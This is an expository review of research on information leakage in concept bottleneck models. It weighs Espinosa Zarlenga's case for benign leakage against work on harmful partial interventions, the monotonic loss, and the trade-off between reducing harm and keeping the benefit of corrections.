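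Label accuracies from different papers are weak evidence of which method is best. Ordinary joint training scored 67.5% on the birds in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, 70.7% in the swap-test experiments, 77.6% in those of Almudévar and colleagues and 82.7% in those of Havasi and colleagues. These differences are larger than most of the methods' gains. The f-CBM bird results are even harder to compare, because they cover only 15 species and the model also receives a text description generated from each bird's attributes.

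Almudévar and colleagues tested several methods under the same conditions. On the bird images, the bottleneck term with medium γ left 2.8% of the omitted information in the scores and gave 77.4% label accuracy. The autoregressive model left 3.9% and gave 75.5%. The difference in leakage is small, given that each figure varied by almost a point between runs. On MPI3D, the autoregressive model's soft scores contained as much omitted information as an ordinary model's (28.2% against 28.1%), but its label accuracy was only 24.2%. Its head received yes-or-no values, so it could not use the extra information. The soft scores could still mislead a user about what they measure.

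*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of model, including the autoregressive and information-bottleneck ones, on bird images and two collections of images with labelled parts. Soft scores leaked more than yes-or-no concepts, but the yes-or-no models often had lower label accuracy and were hard to optimise. The share of evidence for each concept that came from the right part of the image was consistently low.

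## Whether extra information in the concepts is always harmful

When a concept set is incomplete, removing leakage can greatly reduce label accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage and instead control where the extra information goes.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

His argument has four premises:

1. Concept sets are usually incomplete.
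2. A head that receives nothing but the concepts then can't predict the label as well as an ordinary network.
3. A large loss of accuracy makes a model impractical, even if the model is easier to interpret.
4. Extra information can raise accuracy without making corrections to the concepts useless.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Even models that get long concept lists from language models usually remain less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too. To support the third premise, Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people cared more about accuracy than about explanations. That preference will depend on the task, since a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis may prefer a less accurate model that can be checked. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise.

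### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They assume that the representation Ĉᵢ of each concept has two parts: C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. With X for the image, Y for the label, C for the true concepts and −i for "all concepts except i", the conditions are:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

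localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information in the image that helps predict the label but is missing from the true concepts. If a list of animal concepts lacks "scales", the residuals must encode whether the animal has them. Localisation means that the part a correction changes adds as much information about the label as the true concept would. If the residuals already encoded whether the animal has fur, for example, correcting the "fur" score would add little.

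An ordinary concept bottleneck model can't meet the first condition when its concepts are incomplete. Each concept is a single number, and correcting it overwrites the whole number, leaving no residual. In an experiment with only 9 of 85 animal concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga trained such models to work with corrected concepts. They started out more accurate than independently trained models, but their accuracy fell as he corrected more concepts. His defence therefore applies to concept embeddings and to models with extra unnamed units, which he also counts as a form of leakage, but not to an ordinary model in which a black-wings score of 0.75 also encodes the species.

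Sufficiency also applies to good and bad evidence alike. If a pond in the background predicts the species, the residuals must encode it, just as they must encode a missing concept such as tail length. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks, so "benign" means only that the extra information is compatible with accurate predictions and useful corrections on similar data, not that it is a sound basis for a decision.

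### The full-intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures label errors after every concept has been set to its true value:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Here g(x | C := c) is the detector's output with all the concepts corrected and the residuals unchanged. Without residuals, this loss is the one used to train the head in independent training. With residuals, the head has to learn to combine the true concepts with whatever else the detector extracts from the image.

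He proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency. For a given detector, the lowest loss that any head can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the loss can fall further only if the residuals contain more of the missing information. The proof assumes that corrections don't alter the residuals and that the head is flexible enough to use the information, which a linear head may not be.

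Nothing in the loss directly enforces localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it results from simplicity bias, because using the corrected value where it already appears is easier than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained a network without any concept loss but overwrote 22 of its units with true concept values when calculating L_int. When not overwritten, these units predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's label accuracy. This supports his explanation, although 0.81 is far below what training on concept labels achieves.

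He also concedes that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections. A model with separate units for concepts and extra information may meet both conditions even if its head uses only the extra units.

### The test with 22 bird concepts

For his main test, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly kept 7 of the 28 groups of CUB bird concepts, or 22 concepts in total. He compared an independently trained model with a jointly trained one that had 500 extra unnamed units and used the full-intervention loss. Both models had linear heads.

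| | Independent model | Model with 500 extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.90% | 93.65% |

The model with extra units recognised its concepts almost as well and was 25.7 points more accurate. After several corrections, it also did better than the independent model did with all 22 concepts corrected. Without the added loss, corrections did not improve a model of this kind. The same pattern appeared on four other data sets, including one with 717 scene types, provided that the extra information remained after the corrections.

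This settles one claim. Leakage, in the broad sense that includes extra units, does not necessarily make corrections useless.

Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the two heads used the concepts the same way. For each species, he took the five inputs with the largest weights in each head and counted how many appeared in both, which averaged 4.31. Two independent models trained with different random seeds shared 4.45, while a model with extra units but without the added loss shared 2.01 with an independent model. He argues that if the independent model is interpretable, the well-trained leaky one should be too.

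But the five largest weights can match even if most of the decision comes from the extra units. Suppose five concepts have weights of 2 each and scores between 0 and 1, so together they contribute at most 10 to a species' total. If the 500 extra units have weights of 0.1 and activations of 1, they contribute 50, and none of them appears in the top five. The test shows that the named concepts kept their relative importance, but it doesn't show that they drive the prediction.

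The experiment also doesn't show whether the 22 named scores leaked. Their AUC is about the same as in the independent model, but a hidden code can leave AUC almost unchanged. The named scores may also have carried little extra information because the detector had 500 free units to encode it in. In that case, the result would support adding extra units rather than allowing concept scores to leak.

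### What a reader can reconstruct

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* argues against leakage because a person who sees only the concept values can't follow a decision that also depends on leaked information. The paper's example is a cancer model whose score for tumour grade (how aggressive the cells look) also contains information about stage (how far the cancer has spread). Doctors define and use the two separately, so a mixed score could mislead them. If the concept set is incomplete and nobody can extend it, the paper advises concluding that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. It warns that extra channels can turn the model into a black box.

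Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete concept set can't fully explain its predictions either, but seems to confuse why a label is correct with why the model predicted it. A strict model's 22 concepts don't capture everything that makes a bird a Shiny Cowbird, but their values and weights completely explain why the model predicted one. In the leaky model, the concept values explain only part of the prediction, and the reader can't tell how much.

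The two sides also use "interpretable" differently. Espinosa Zarlenga uses measures common in the field (concept accuracy, the effect of corrections and the head's weights) and argues that objections without a measurable definition can't be tested. Debot and Marra (2025) distinguish two kinds of interpretability in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. A model is functionally interpretable if people can understand how its head turns inputs into a label, and representation interpretable if all of those inputs have a meaning people can understand. A linear head with 500 unnamed inputs is functionally interpretable but not representation interpretable.

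They also make the objection measurable with the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of inputs whose predicted label stays the same when the extra channel receives a value that doesn't depend on the input. If doing this to Espinosa Zarlenga's model reduced its accuracy to the independent model's 47.6%, at least 25.7% of its predictions would have to change, so its score could be at most 74.3%. By this standard, the leaky model would be less interpretable, even though it responds better to corrections.

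An incomplete concept set may justify some extra information, but a model trained for accuracy can easily use more than it needs. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy used their extra channels heavily, even on a digit-addition task whose concepts were sufficient. They then penalised differences between predictions made with and without the channel. In a linear model that judged whether a face looked young, this penalty moved the largest weights from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

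Successful corrections don't reveal this reliance. In concept embedding models, training with corrections can also create a new kind of leak. A correction selects the vector for the true concept value, so the model can learn to put more class information into that vector than into the other vector. Part of the benefit of correcting "grey legs" would then come from class information unrelated to legs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports this effect on one of three data sets.

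### How a correct concept can produce a worse prediction

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, test the theory itself. They define intervention harm as the increase in average label loss when a user replaces predicted concepts with their true values, and prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

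Their proof uses one known concept C and one omitted property U, each present half the time and independent of the other. For birds, C could be grey legs and U a long tail. The label is a number, Y = C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The detector outputs Ĉ, which differs from C with probability p. An extra unit Z is 1 if Ĉ and U differ and 0 otherwise. The head recovers U from Ĉ and Z, then calculates the label.

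Suppose b is 10, and a bird has grey legs and a short tail, so its label is 1. The detector misses the grey legs:

| | Grey legs | Extra unit | Tail inferred by the head | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | no | 0 | short | 0 |
| After correction | yes | 0 | long | 11 |

The correction fixes the legs but breaks the code for the tail, because the extra unit still refers to the old, wrong value. The error grows from 1 to 10. Over all birds, the average squared error rises from p to b²p, or from 0.01 to 1 when p = 0.01.

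Neither condition for benign leakage detects the problem. Given the true legs, the extra unit reveals the tail except in a fraction p of cases, so sufficiency nearly holds when p is small. Localisation holds because the grey-legs score adds one bit of information about the label, just as the true concept would. But localisation compares only amounts of information, and part of what the score adds is about the tail.

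The theorem therefore disproves the claim that the two conditions are enough to make corrections safe. How serious this is depends on the error measure. The model makes the wrong prediction with probability p both before and after correction, so its accuracy doesn't change. The squared error can grow without limit only because the label values can. If they were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the harm would always be less than p. If the four labels were classes, however, the log loss after a bad correction would be infinite, because an ideal head would be certain about the tail and would give the true class zero probability.

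The theorem also does not show that the full-intervention loss would produce this code. If the extra unit recorded the tail, predictions before correction would be just as good, and the loss with the true concept would fall to zero. Training that fully minimised both losses would favour this simpler solution.

Another remedy is to update the extra units when a user corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, predict how the concepts and extra units vary together for each image. With z for the logits, μ for their predicted means and Σ for their covariances, correcting all the concepts (c) shifts the mean of the extra units (r) by

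Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

In the example, the grey-legs score and the extra unit are always equal for a short-tailed bird and always opposite for a long-tailed one. A covariance that depends on the image could represent this, so correcting the grey-legs score could also change the extra unit. But the model would have to learn the right covariance, and if it treated the two as independent, the extra unit wouldn't change.

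### Partial corrections and the monotonic loss

The full-intervention loss covers only the case in which a user corrects every concept. In practice, a user might check three out of fifty. With 50 concepts, there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of corrections, and the loss constrains only one of them. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

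L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S))

Here ℓ(S) is the label loss after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. Training samples five such steps per batch, from the first correction to the last. This loss can change the head and the extra units but not the concept scores, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

They tested it on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts, using the original per-image labels. Each model had 32 extra units. They corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and called an order harmful if the average loss ever rose above its starting value by more than 10⁻⁸ nats. The results, averaged over the 80 concept sets, were:

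| | Full-intervention loss only | With monotonic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest harm found with partial corrections | 0.0054 nats | 0.0004 nats |
| Label accuracy | 78.21% | 78.11% |

With the full-intervention loss, correcting all the concepts reduced the label loss by 0.0019 nats, as intended, instead of increasing it by 0.0198. But correcting only some of the concepts could still do harm. Harm was also greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage most necessary.

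The 91.2% figure is less serious than it sounds because the threshold is so low. An increase of 0.0054 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about 0.5%, for example from 70% to 69.6%. However, these increases are averages over all test images, so a correction could make predictions much worse for a few birds while slightly improving the rest.

The full-intervention loss also made the concepts somewhat less accurate, raising their mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the error only to 0.146. So the added loss does not always preserve concept quality as well as it did in the 22-concept test.

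### When less harm means less help

Harm is measured relative to the model's uncorrected prediction, so a model can also show less harm because that prediction was worse. Suppose one model's loss rises from 0.80 to 0.81 after a correction, while another's falls from 0.90 to 0.89. Only the first model shows harm, but its loss is lower both before and after the correction.

Lai, Yue and colleagues found this effect when they repeated the bird experiment in *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026). The monotonic loss reduced harm but increased label loss in all 80 concept sets, and almost all of that increase appeared before any correction. This is compatible with Verghese and colleagues' finding that accuracy barely changed, because label loss also depends on how much probability the model gives the correct species.

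A model can also do less harm by responding less to every correction, including the useful ones. To detect this, Lai and colleagues separate the average increase in loss, H, from the average decrease, G:

loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

They applied this to breast ultrasound, where a radiologist might correct a concept such as the margin of a lesion before the model judges whether it is malignant. One training method minimised the average loss over possible corrections, and the other the worst loss. Both started from the same uncorrected predictions. The worst-case method did less harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced the benefit by more than it reduced the harm, so its corrected predictions were worse every time. Choosing between the methods by harm alone would have meant picking the less helpful one on all three collections of images.
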